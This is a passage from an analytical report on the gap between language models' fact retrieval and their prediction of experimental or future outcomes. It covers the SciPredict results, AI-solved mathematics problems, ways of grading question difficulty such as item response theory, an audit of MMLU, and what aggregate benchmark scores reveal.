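A model that chains stated facts almost perfectly when it thinks must make most of its prediction errors for other reasons, such as choosing the wrong facts, giving them the wrong weight, or facing an outcome that the facts don't settle. With thinking, Opus 4.5 missed about 3% of Greenblatt's chained questions. GPT-5.2 missed 16% of the DeR2 questions with the concepts supplied, and GPT-5.4 missed about 20% of CUSP's mechanism questions. The models and questions differ, so comparing these scores gives only a rough idea of how much error the other causes explain.

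## How much of the gap is unpredictability?

Part of the gap exists because some outcomes are uncertain until they happen, but it is hard to measure how much. On SciPredict, a test built from recent experiments, human experts did about as badly as the models, so many of the outcomes were probably hard for anyone to predict. Mathematical proof has no such uncertainty, and models now prove results that people had failed to prove for decades.

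### The best possible score

Let *p* be the probability that an event happens, given everything that anyone could know when the forecast is due. A "yes" forecast is right with probability *p* and a "no" forecast with probability 1 − *p*, so the best expected accuracy is the larger of the two, max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

If the forecaster gives a probability *q* instead, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

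Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The lowest expected Brier score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*). For a whole test, the highest expected accuracy is the average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*) over all the questions, and the lowest expected Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*).

When somebody has already recorded the answer, *p* is 0 or 1 for anyone with access to the record, so the best possible accuracy is 100% and the best possible Brier score is 0. If every event in a forecasting test has *p* = 0.7, the best expected scores are 70% and 0.21. A perfect forecaster would then show a gap of 30 points in accuracy between retrieval and prediction. Correcting for chance on yes/no questions lowers the 70% to 40% and leaves the 100% unchanged, which widens the gap to 60 points.

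Brier scores on such a test also have little room to vary. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, while a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. A model that scores 0.23 looks weak but has made half of the possible improvement.

Two tests can have the same accuracy limit and different Brier limits. If half the events have *p* = 0.9 and the other half have *p* = 0.5, the best accuracy is still 70%, but the best Brier score is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17.

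Nobody can observe *p* for a one-off event. If 70% of the events in a test happen, each may have had a 70% chance, and then no forecaster can expect to get more than 70% of the questions right. The same outcomes could also arise if 70% of the events were bound to happen and the rest were bound not to, in which case a well-informed forecaster could get every question right.

The limit on predictability must still be at least as high as the best score anyone achieves without luck or hindsight. If people really can get 73% on CUSP's yes/no questions about AI, for example, a model near 50% has room to improve. Where the best AI systems match expert forecasters, as on Metaculus, both may be close to the limit or missing the same evidence.

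### Predicting the results of 405 experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested whether models can predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its 405 questions are based on papers that first appeared after March 31, 2025. For each paper, a specialist described the experiment and what the researchers measured, wrote a question about the result, and listed background facts that might help. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000.

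Fifteen models answered the questions without web search. A separate group of human experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, answered the same questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models and the experts answered correctly. Only the last column shows results when the background facts were provided.

| | All questions | Multiple-choice | Free-response | Numerical | All, with background |
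|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 36.2 | 22.4 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 12.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Human experts | 20.2 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 8.9 | 21.0 |

Scale AI, which led the *SciPredict* study, evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them. In April 2026, the *SciPredict* leaderboard listed the same 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Llama 3.1 8B last. All 15 came out in 2025 or earlier, so the GPT-6 models may score much higher.

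The experts scored 20% overall, but better prediction is possible. Gemini 3 Pro got 42% of the multiple-choice questions right when it had the background facts, so the highest achievable score on those questions must be at least about that high. The experts may also have sometimes worked outside their fields. Sehwag and colleagues matched people to questions by specialty, but the specialties they list for the physics and chemistry questions include zoology.

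### Why the scores are so low

The experts scored 26.5% on multiple-choice questions, which is about what blind guessing would give. Each question has three or four options, so a guesser would get 25–33% right if only one option is correct. Some questions may have more than one correct option, which would make guessing harder.

The best possible accuracy on numerical questions can be very low even when the experiment is repeatable. One question is how far the output of an optical modulator, a device that uses voltage to control light, drifts over 16 minutes. The accepted range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. A forecaster who knew only that the drift was between 0 and 16 decibels, with every value equally likely, would be right at most 10% of the time, because the accepted range covers a tenth of the possible values. The models and experts scored between 8% and 16% on numerical questions.

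An engineer who had already measured a similar modulator could predict the drift much better, so the limit depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the experiment. The question gives the modulator's dimensions and how it was made, but the drift probably also depends on material details that it omits.

Free-response questions are hard partly because of how they are scored. One question is about mice that have learned to fear a cage where they received shocks. The researchers switched dopamine signals on or off in two parts of the brain while the mice were losing this fear, and the question asks what each change did. An answer counts as correct only if it meets all seven grading criteria. A forecaster with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would get full credit 0.8⁷ = 21% of the time. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro's free-response score rises from 22% to 38%, and the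 experts' from 22% to 36%.

Sehwag and colleagues attribute most wrong answers to errors of reasoning or fact. They used a language model to classify the errors, and it marked an average of 87% of wrong answers as having logical flaws and 80% as having factual or extraction errors (many had both). But if the classifier had access to the real result, it could easily have marked a sensible prediction as flawed because it turned out wrong. The mix of errors was also similar on questions that experts had rated as predictable, where bad luck should matter less. The classification therefore doesn't seem to distinguish poor reasoning from unpredictability.

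### Background facts helped only a little

The background facts raised models' scores by about 3 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.2 to 5.8. The experts gained less than one point, or three questions. Both gains are much smaller than the 10 to 20 points that models often gained in the experiments described earlier, where researchers supplied the relevant facts.

One reason is that the facts in SciPredict often aren't enough to answer the question. Those for the modulator include the fact that more optical power makes the output less stable, but no figures. Those for a question about which of three copper catalysts breaks down hydrogen peroxide fastest cover why engineers want less harmful rocket fuels. A small gain from facts like these doesn't show that the models already had all the knowledge they needed.

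When Sehwag and colleagues turned the background facts into questions, every model could answer more than 70% of them. Yet removing the facts a model already knew from the list it was given still lowered most models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.3% with the full list and 24.4% with the shortened one. This fits the evidence that models don't always recall or use what they have stored, although a difference of 3 points is only about 12 questions.

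Asking models to write their own background facts before answering lowered the scores of more than half of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 22.6% to 19.2%) and o3-mini (from 19.8% to 15.0%). Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably tell which knowledge would help. The strongest models' scores didn't fall. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 23.1% to 25.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at about 25%.

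### Experts can tell which results they can predict

SciPredict found that experts were much better than models at judging which experimental results they could predict. Both groups rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated 1 to about 80% on those they rated 5, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

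A laboratory could rely on an expert's prediction where the expert rates the outcome as highly predictable, and run the experiment where the rating is low. The models' ratings can't be used this way. Some models also rated almost everything as predictable. o3-mini's ratings averaged 4.4, compared with 2.9 for the experts.

The 80% applies to only a small part of the test. Let *f* be the share of questions that the experts rated 5, and suppose they got at least 5% of the others right. Since their overall score was 20.2%,

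0.80*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*) ≤ 0.202

This gives *f* ≤ 0.20, so they rated at most about a fifth of the questions as very feasible. The true share is probably smaller, because they should have done better than 5% on the questions they rated in between. If they gave only 20 questions the top rating and got 16 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy on those questions would run from about 56% to 94%.

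High feasibility ratings can also reflect retrieval rather than prediction. One question asks for a statistic describing how the number of protons varies between collisions of gold nuclei at a particle accelerator. The expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the result very feasible to predict. To explain the answer, the expert cited a specific figure in a paper on an earlier experiment with the same detector, which had found about 0.4. The models had no web search, so they would have needed to remember that measurement.

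The 5% at the other end of the scale is surprisingly low, since blind guessing would give at least 25% on multiple-choice questions with one correct option. Either few of the questions rated 1 were of this kind, or experts found the wrong options more tempting than the right one. The second explanation is plausible because reviewers checked that the wrong options followed from reasonable but mistaken assumptions. Where that happened, accuracy was low because experts were misled, not because the result was random.

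The experts' ratings seem to measure something about the questions, not only what each expert happened to know. When Sehwag and colleagues sorted the questions by these ratings, the models' accuracy rose with the rating too. The models were better at predicting the more predictable results but couldn't identify which results those were.

Question format explains part of this pattern. The experts gave numerical questions an average rating of 2.4, compared with about 3.0 for the other two formats, and everyone did worst on numerical questions. But format can't explain why the experts' accuracy reached 80%, since they didn't average above 27% on any format.

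Some models' ratings also varied sensibly with format. Gemini 3 Pro gave numerical questions an average rating of 2.5 and got 13% of them right, while it gave multiple-choice questions an average of 3.9 and got 36% right. Its ratings were therefore somewhat informative, although much less useful than the experts'.

These results suggest that unpredictability accounts for a large share of the errors, but they don't quantify it. The clearest evidence of a weakness in the models would be low accuracy on the questions that experts rated 5. Experts got 80% of those questions right, so most of the results were predictable, and any large shortfall by the models must come from missing knowledge, poor recall or poor reasoning.

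### Mathematical proof has no such limit

An open mathematical problem is a prediction task under the definition used here, because nobody has recorded the answer and it has to be inferred. Unlike the result of an experiment, the answer already follows from the axioms, except for the few statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. With those excluded, *p* is 0 or 1 and a perfect reasoner would score 100%, so open problems test inference without unpredictability.

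Models now do extremely well on math problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. A few years earlier, people mocked the best models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably.

The most famous recent result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's Claude models. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

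Such proofs also show that models can apply stored knowledge to unfamiliar problems. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers on October 6, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. One mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognized a favorite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The model had used it to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. The model had to recall the technique and recognize that it applied.

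A general inability to reason therefore can't explain the gap in current models, and it probably doesn't explain much of the gap for the models in SciPredict either. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, before several of the SciPredict models came out, although Sehwag and colleagues did not test those systems.

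Models can still fail at reasoning, even in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. Unpredictability can explain almost none of the failures, but they don't show that the model reasons badly, because mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems.

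The 6% also can't be compared with the 25% on SciPredict, because a mathematical success means proving something nobody knew how to prove, while a correct answer on SciPredict may be a lucky guess among four options.

Another advantage of proof is that a model can check its own work. It can try many approaches and discard those with a faulty step. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A model predicting an experiment's result can also try many lines of thought, but it can't check which one is right until somebody runs the experiment.

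Based on SciPredict scores, skill at hard questions with settled answers seems to carry over only partly to predicting experimental results. Across the 15 models, these scores had a correlation of about 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. With so few models, even that correlation could be due to chance.

Running the newest models on SciPredict would help show how much of the gap is due to unpredictability. If models that can prove major theorems scored 60%, many results that seemed unpredictable in 2025 would have been only difficult to predict. If they still scored about 25%, it would be more likely that the descriptions leave out information that nobody can infer.

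## How does the gap change as questions get harder?

Researchers don't yet know whether the gap grows as questions get harder. Scores fall on harder questions of every kind, but few studies have compared retrieval and prediction questions of equal difficulty. In the most detailed study, an audit of the exam benchmark MMLU, questions that needed deeper reasoning lowered strong models' scores only slightly more than weak models' scores, after a correction for guessing.

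### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

A model that gets 90% of retrieval questions and 60% of prediction questions right may be bad at prediction, but if well-informed people get the same scores, the prediction questions are probably just harder. Anyone could reverse the gap by pairing obscure facts with easy predictions, such as whether a dropped glass will break. The pooled medical results described earlier did not separate question type from difficulty.

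Difficulty also affects the gap in percentage points through arithmetic alone. A model scores near 100% on both retrieval and prediction questions when they are very easy, and near 25% on both when they are very hard and have four options. The gap can be large only between these extremes, so it may widen and then narrow as questions get harder, even if the model's relative skill at prediction stays the same.

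To deal with either problem, researchers need a way to grade difficulty. They can use people's error rates, experts' ratings, the number of steps a question requires, or models' error rates.

### Questions that people find hard

*Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used 104 problems from Rosalind, a website that teaches bioinformatics. A typical problem asks for the protein that an RNA sequence encodes, and each has one exact answer. The paper graded each problem's difficulty by the share of people who solved it among those who tried, which ranged from 25% to 91% across the problems.

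The table shows how many problems four models solved among the 20 that people found easiest and the 20 they found hardest. On average, 82% of people solved the easiest problems and 41% solved the hardest.

| Model | Easiest 20 for people | Hardest 20 for people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8 | 7 |

GPT-5.2's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama-3's results were hardly related to how hard the problems were for people. On average, 62% of people solved the problems Llama-3 got right, and 61% solved the ones it got wrong. For GPT-5.2, these figures were 64% and 53%.

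Human success rates are an imperfect guide to difficulty, partly because people choose which problems to try. On Rosalind, 68,760 people tried the most popular problem and only 110 tried the least popular. Those 110 were probably more skilled than average, so their success rate makes the problem look easier than it is.

Models also make mistakes that people rarely make. When asked to translate an RNA sequence, GPT-4o worked out the right amino acids in the right order but misspelled the protein in its final answer. Conversely, *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. Still, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved.

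For retrieval questions, much of the mismatch probably comes from what the training text covers. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on Japanese quiz questions. The models had more trouble than people when the answer had no Wikipedia entry or was a number.

Rosalind scores fall as problems get harder. They can't show how the retrieval-prediction gap changes, because nearly all the problems require working out an answer and there is no matching set of factual questions.

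### Expert ratings and step counts

Expert ratings don't require thousands of people to answer each question. They were informative in SciPredict, where models did better on results that experts had rated more predictable.

But difficulty ratings written for people may not match what is difficult for a model. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French trivia labeled beginner, confirmed or expert. Average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on confirmed and 48% on expert. On the six topics where models scored lowest, they stayed near chance at all three levels, while five French speakers did gradually worse from beginner to expert. This suggests that a model that knows little about a topic lacks even the easy facts. However, the researchers picked those topics because models scored badly on them, and a model already near chance on beginner questions is unlikely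 to score much lower on harder ones.

Counting steps seems more objective. On the two-step and three-step questions described earlier, models that answered without thinking did much worse when a question required one more fact. But a question with more steps doesn't necessarily require harder reasoning. If a model gets each of ten simple additions right 95% of the time and only a perfect set counts, it passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, call this amalgamation and warn that it makes models look less capable than they are.

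### When models' own errors define difficulty

Researchers who already have models' scores may call a question hard if models do badly on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, using 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital. Six models from 2025 answered each case three times, and two physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment, for a total of 3 to 15 points. The researchers then sorted the cases by their average score across all six models into 18 easy, 18 medium and 18 hard ones.

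Liu and colleagues conclude that differences between models widen on harder cases, but they call this analysis exploratory and "potentially circular". Gemini 3 Pro's score fell 1.3 points, from 14.5 on the easy cases to 13.2 on the hard ones, while Grok 4's fell 3.5 points, from 14.3 to 10.8.

Defining the hard cases by their scores is circular. If all 54 cases were equally hard and scores varied only by chance, the 18 lowest-scoring cases would still form a "hard" group on which the models appeared to do worse. Liu and colleagues' variance figures imply that about three quarters of the variation between case averages reflects real differences in difficulty. The rest, which is due to chance, would account for roughly half a point of the average 2.2-point drop.

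Comparisons between the models are less certain. Each model's score makes up a sixth of the average used to sort the cases, so a model with very uneven scores pulls its own bad cases into the hard group. This can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-5.1 varied most between repeated runs but had the second-smallest drop. Sorting the cases for each model by the other five models' average score would remove the effect.

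Difficulty grades based on models' attempts may also be noisy. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tried to estimate a problem's difficulty from models' internal activity. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for contest mathematics, but at only 0.58 with grades based on models' attempts at school mathematics. The two sets contain different problems, so noise is only one possible reason for the lower correlation.

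### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, and a 27% chance if *b* is 2. If *a* is 2 instead of 1, those chances become 88% and 12%.

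A simpler, one-parameter version gives every question the same discrimination, which is often unrealistic. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks.

The formula also shows why a constant gap can seem to change with difficulty. In the next table, each prediction question is one unit harder than its paired retrieval question. The model has θ = 0, every question has *a* = 1, and guessing is impossible.

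| Difficulty (retrieval, prediction) | Retrieval | Prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −3 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 3, 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The first row should be read with the prediction question at −3, which is harder than −4. The gap in percentage points rises eightfold and then falls, though the difference in difficulty never changes. Anyone who claims that the gap widens on harder questions therefore needs to specify the scale.

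IRT doesn't remove the circularity, because it still estimates difficulty from models' errors. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prefer IRT to a simple failure rate because it accounts for how capable the failing models are. But they use the one-parameter version, which ranks questions in the same order as failure rates do when every model is tested on every question.

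This can hide the gap. If prediction questions are harder for models than for people, IRT will give them higher difficulty estimates. Matching retrieval and prediction questions on those estimates then removes the gap, because models will on average do equally well on both sets. The comparison can still show that one model has a larger gap than another. But testing whether models in general are worse at prediction requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from models. For example, if people find two sets of questions equally hard and models do worse on the prediction set, models have a weakness in prediction that people don't have.

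Even a comparison between models needs separate ability scores for recalling facts and reasoning from them. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the standard formulas assume a model with higher overall ability is more likely to succeed on every question. Those formulas can't describe two models when one is better at recall and the other is better at reasoning.

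Both sets must also contain questions of similar difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulty in 25 benchmarks and found that 10 had questions heavily concentrated in part of the range. If the retrieval questions are mostly easy and the prediction questions mostly hard, there may be too few of similar difficulty to compare.

A question's estimated difficulty can also change with the language it is asked in. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter item response model to the same MMLU questions in different languages. Difficulty rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average between languages, although estimates from different groups of models agreed well within each language.

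### MMLU-Pro and the idea that MMLU tests knowledge

MMLU contains 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Wang, Ma and colleagues argued in *MMLU-Pro* (2024) that most of these questions test knowledge and require little reasoning. Their main evidence was that models gained little from thinking before they answered. Thinking raised GPT-4o's score from 87.2% to 88.7% on MMLU, but from 53.5% to 72.6% on their harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

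GPT-4o had much less room to improve on MMLU, where some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. But thinking also removed a smaller share of its errors on MMLU (12%) than on MMLU-Pro (41%). Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, had plenty of room to improve on MMLU, yet thinking lowered its score from 66.6% to 62.7%. The diagnosis is therefore plausible for 2024 models, although later experiments have shown that thinking can improve recall as well as reasoning.

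We can't tell from MMLU-Pro which change made thinking more useful, because Wang and colleagues changed several things at once. They added new questions, many of them requiring calculation, and increased the number of options to ten. They also removed any MMLU question that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly. This filter cut 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, so it changed the mix of subjects as well as the difficulty.

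### Paquin and Jain's audit of MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) examined the same idea by fitting the two-parameter version of IRT to 1,000 open models' answers to all 14,042 questions. The newest model families included Llama 3 and Qwen2, both from 2024. Many entries were variants of the same model, and the full set covered only 50 distinct combinations of model family and size.

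Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the 1,000 models had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between estimates from early and recent models was lower, at 0.83, so which questions are hard for models has shifted somewhat over time.

Paquin and Jain then tried to explain difficulty from the wording of the questions. Their nine features covered reasoning depth, the number of operations, two measures of sentence structure, the density of named entities, rare words, concrete words, the nesting of meanings, and negation. They measured reasoning depth with a program that picked out words and symbols that signal an operation and gave each a weight, such as 1 for "and" and 4 for a causal conditional. The program then linked the ones that depend on each other and found the chain with the greatest total weight.

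The comparison used two groups of questions, following the division made by MMLU's designers. The 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) represented reasoning, and the other 10,889 represented retrieval.

After the strictest corrections, named-entity density was the only feature whose relationship with difficulty clearly differed between STEM and other subjects. STEM questions with a higher density of named entities tended to be harder, but density had almost no relationship with difficulty in other subjects. Paquin and Jain suggest that a name in a STEM question is often a condition the solver has to use, while a name in a history question helps the model recall the relevant fact.

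Their data don't establish this explanation. If names helped recall, non-STEM questions with more names should be easier, but the relationship there was essentially zero. The software they used to find entities also normally tags numbers and quantities, so the entity count in STEM questions may partly reflect how much calculation they required. The effect is also small. An increase of one standard deviation in entity density was associated with a 0.14 standard deviation increase in difficulty.

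Reasoning depth is more relevant to how the gap changes, and it was related to difficulty in about the same way in STEM and non-STEM questions. Each extra unit of depth went with an increase in difficulty of 0.060 in STEM and 0.062 outside it. If STEM questions mainly tested reasoning and the others mainly tested recall, we would expect depth to matter more in STEM.

### How guessing exaggerated the effect of reasoning depth

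Paquin and Jain also asked whether deeper STEM questions lower strong models' scores more than weak models'. For each of the 1,000 models, they estimated the slope of accuracy against question depth. At first the effect looked very large. The correlation between this slope and the model's ability was −0.77, so accuracy tended to fall more steeply for stronger models.

Guessing alone can produce this pattern. On four-option questions, a model that can't answer any of them and guesses scores 25% on both shallow and deep questions, so its score can't fall. A model that can answer 80% of the shallow questions and 60% of the deep ones, and guesses on the rest, scores 85% and 70%. The second model looks more sensitive to depth because its score starts above chance and has room to fall.

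To measure this effect, Paquin and Jain ran the same analysis on simulated answers. The simulation had a 25% guessing floor, and depth affected models of every ability equally.

| Models included | Real correlation | Simulated correlation | Simulated as share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.90 | 116% |
| Without the weakest quarter | −0.51 | −0.36 | 69% |
| Without the weakest half | −0.40 | −0.12 | 30% |

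In the full sample, the 25% floor alone produced a stronger correlation than the one observed. Among the better half of the models, which rarely score near 25%, the floor accounted for less than a third of the observed correlation.

Paquin and Jain therefore built the guessing floor into the IRT formula and estimated the effect again. An increase of one standard deviation in depth lowered the log-odds of knowing the answer by 0.300 for an average model and by 0.386 for a model one unit more able. On questions that each model would otherwise get right 62.5% of the time, accuracy would fall by 5.6 percentage points for the average model and 7.1 for the stronger one. Stronger models seem to lose slightly more, by about 1.5 points.

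Even this small effect depends on a rough measure of reasoning. After controlling for length, the depth measure correlated only weakly (0.155) with the number of calculation steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and not at all with human difficulty ratings on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Does MMLU mainly measure retrieval?

MMLU's overall score depends mostly on non-STEM questions, which make up about 78% of the benchmark. Paquin and Jain conclude that the score mainly reflects factual retrieval rather than reasoning, but their numbers don't support a claim that strong.

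Whether a question belongs to a STEM subject is a poor proxy for whether it requires reasoning. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology requires a lot of recall, while formal logic, which requires inference, falls outside STEM. Wang and colleagues had already described MMLU's questions as mostly knowledge-driven, "especially in the STEM subjects". If that description is right, the audit compared two groups of questions that both rely heavily on retrieval.

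Models also ranked almost identically by ability in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.965. IRT with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than IRT with one. Across about 700,000 answers, the improvement was statistically clear but tiny for each answer. A few models stood out, such as Qwen2-72B, which was considerably better at STEM than its other results suggest.

The high correlation doesn't rule out a gap. The models ranged from 3 million to over 180 billion parameters, and almost any two tests will rank such a varied group similarly. Correlation also doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so it could be perfect even if every model scored 20 points lower on STEM.

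The nine text features explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. Most of the rest may be impossible to predict from the wording, since a language model given the whole question and its options explained only about 13%. Some of the unexplained variation comes from faulty questions. Other researchers had checked 5,984 of the questions and flagged 6% as erroneous. The flagged questions had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. Models appear to fail questions whose answer keys are wrong, which raises the IRT difficulty estimates for those questions. Removing the flagged questions did not change Paquin and Jain's main results.

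Several of their tests also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The strictest test of whether the nine features together behaved differently in STEM gave p = 0.06, and the test of whether they explained more of the difficulty there gave p = 0.08.

Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best at STEM, so someone who needs a model for STEM work might choose badly from the overall ranking. But this isn't evidence of a special difference between retrieval and reasoning, because ranking the models on random groups of 19 whole subjects also replaced 22% of the top 50. Ranking them on random sets of questions the same size as the STEM set replaced 14%.

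### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by rating the questions themselves, instead of using human or model error rates. They wrote 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with scores running from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand). At each level, the share of people who could answer is supposed to be about a tenth of the share at the level below, so roughly one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. This is a rule of thumb that they haven't checked against people's results.

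A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an IRT estimate, a model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

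Unlike a single score, these ratings can show whether a model struggles with the knowledge or the reasoning that questions require. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to think before answering, scored 62% on the easy version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. It scored 59% on the science questions in GPQA, which required less reasoning but more scientific knowledge. On the hard version of OlymMATH, which required more reasoning than the easy version but similar knowledge, it scored 13%.

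Across 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Training models to think before answering improved their quantitative and logical reasoning. A large model without this training should therefore have more trouble as questions require more reasoning, while a small model with it should have more trouble as questions require more knowledge.

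The ratings are informative about difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which questions each model would get right. When comparing a question a model got right with one it got wrong, the predictions ranked the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time, and 75% on benchmarks left out of the training data, compared with 50% by chance.

The ratings are less reliable at the top of the scale, where there were few questions. Some of the best models' abilities were above 5, beyond the range the questions covered. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a human consensus, but the five people behind that consensus were all on the research team.

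The questions also came from benchmarks with settled answers, and none of the 18 scales measures how predictable an outcome is. Zhou and colleagues' method can compare recall with reasoning at a given level of demand, but doing the same for forecasts would require a scale for predictability, perhaps based on expert ratings like SciPredict's.

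## What can an aggregate score tell us?

An aggregate score roughly shows how capable a model is overall, but it can't show how well the model predicts. Suppose model A scores 90 on retrieval and 50 on prediction, while model B scores 80 and 68. If both tests count equally, B wins 74 to 70. If retrieval counts for 77.55% of the total, A wins 81.0 to 77.3.

The second weight comes from a real benchmark, MMLU. It is the share of questions outside STEM subjects, which Paquin and Jain treat as retrieval, and simply reflects how many questions each subject has.

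The order flips when A's 10-point lead on retrieval exactly cancels B's 18-point lead on prediction. If *w* is the weight on retrieval, this happens when

10*w* = 18(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 18/28, or about 64%.

The retrieval weight at which the ranking flips depends on the answer format. If the retrieval questions have four options and the prediction questions are yes/no, correcting for chance turns A's scores into 87 for retrieval and 0 for prediction, and B's into 73 and 36. A's prediction score falls to 0 because its original 50 was no better than guessing. The ranking now flips at a retrieval weight of 73%.

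No weighting suits every purpose. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real models have such uneven profiles.

### Why one number often works

Researchers use factor analysis to study this. They start with a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. In the simplest version, there is one general factor:

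score = loading × general ability + remainder

The loading measures how closely a benchmark follows general ability. If the remainders are small, one number per model nearly reproduces the whole table.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. It used scores for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instruction following, and economically valuable work. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all the others, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The best single summary number captured 79% of the variation in scores. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of exactly 0.79, it would capture (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 = 81%.

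Other collections give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for its first factor, although up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce.

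A model's aggregate score is enough to make a decent guess about its score on a similar benchmark that it hasn't been tested on. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of the four economic benchmarks from their average on the other 11, and the average explained 77% of the variation.

The guess is less reliable for prediction, because none of the 12 benchmarks tests forecasts of events or experimental results. Models' scores on SciPredict, which does test prediction, were only loosely related to their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the academic benchmarks on such leaderboards.

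### What does the general factor measure?

A strong general factor doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Height and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words, but the link mostly disappears among children of the same age.

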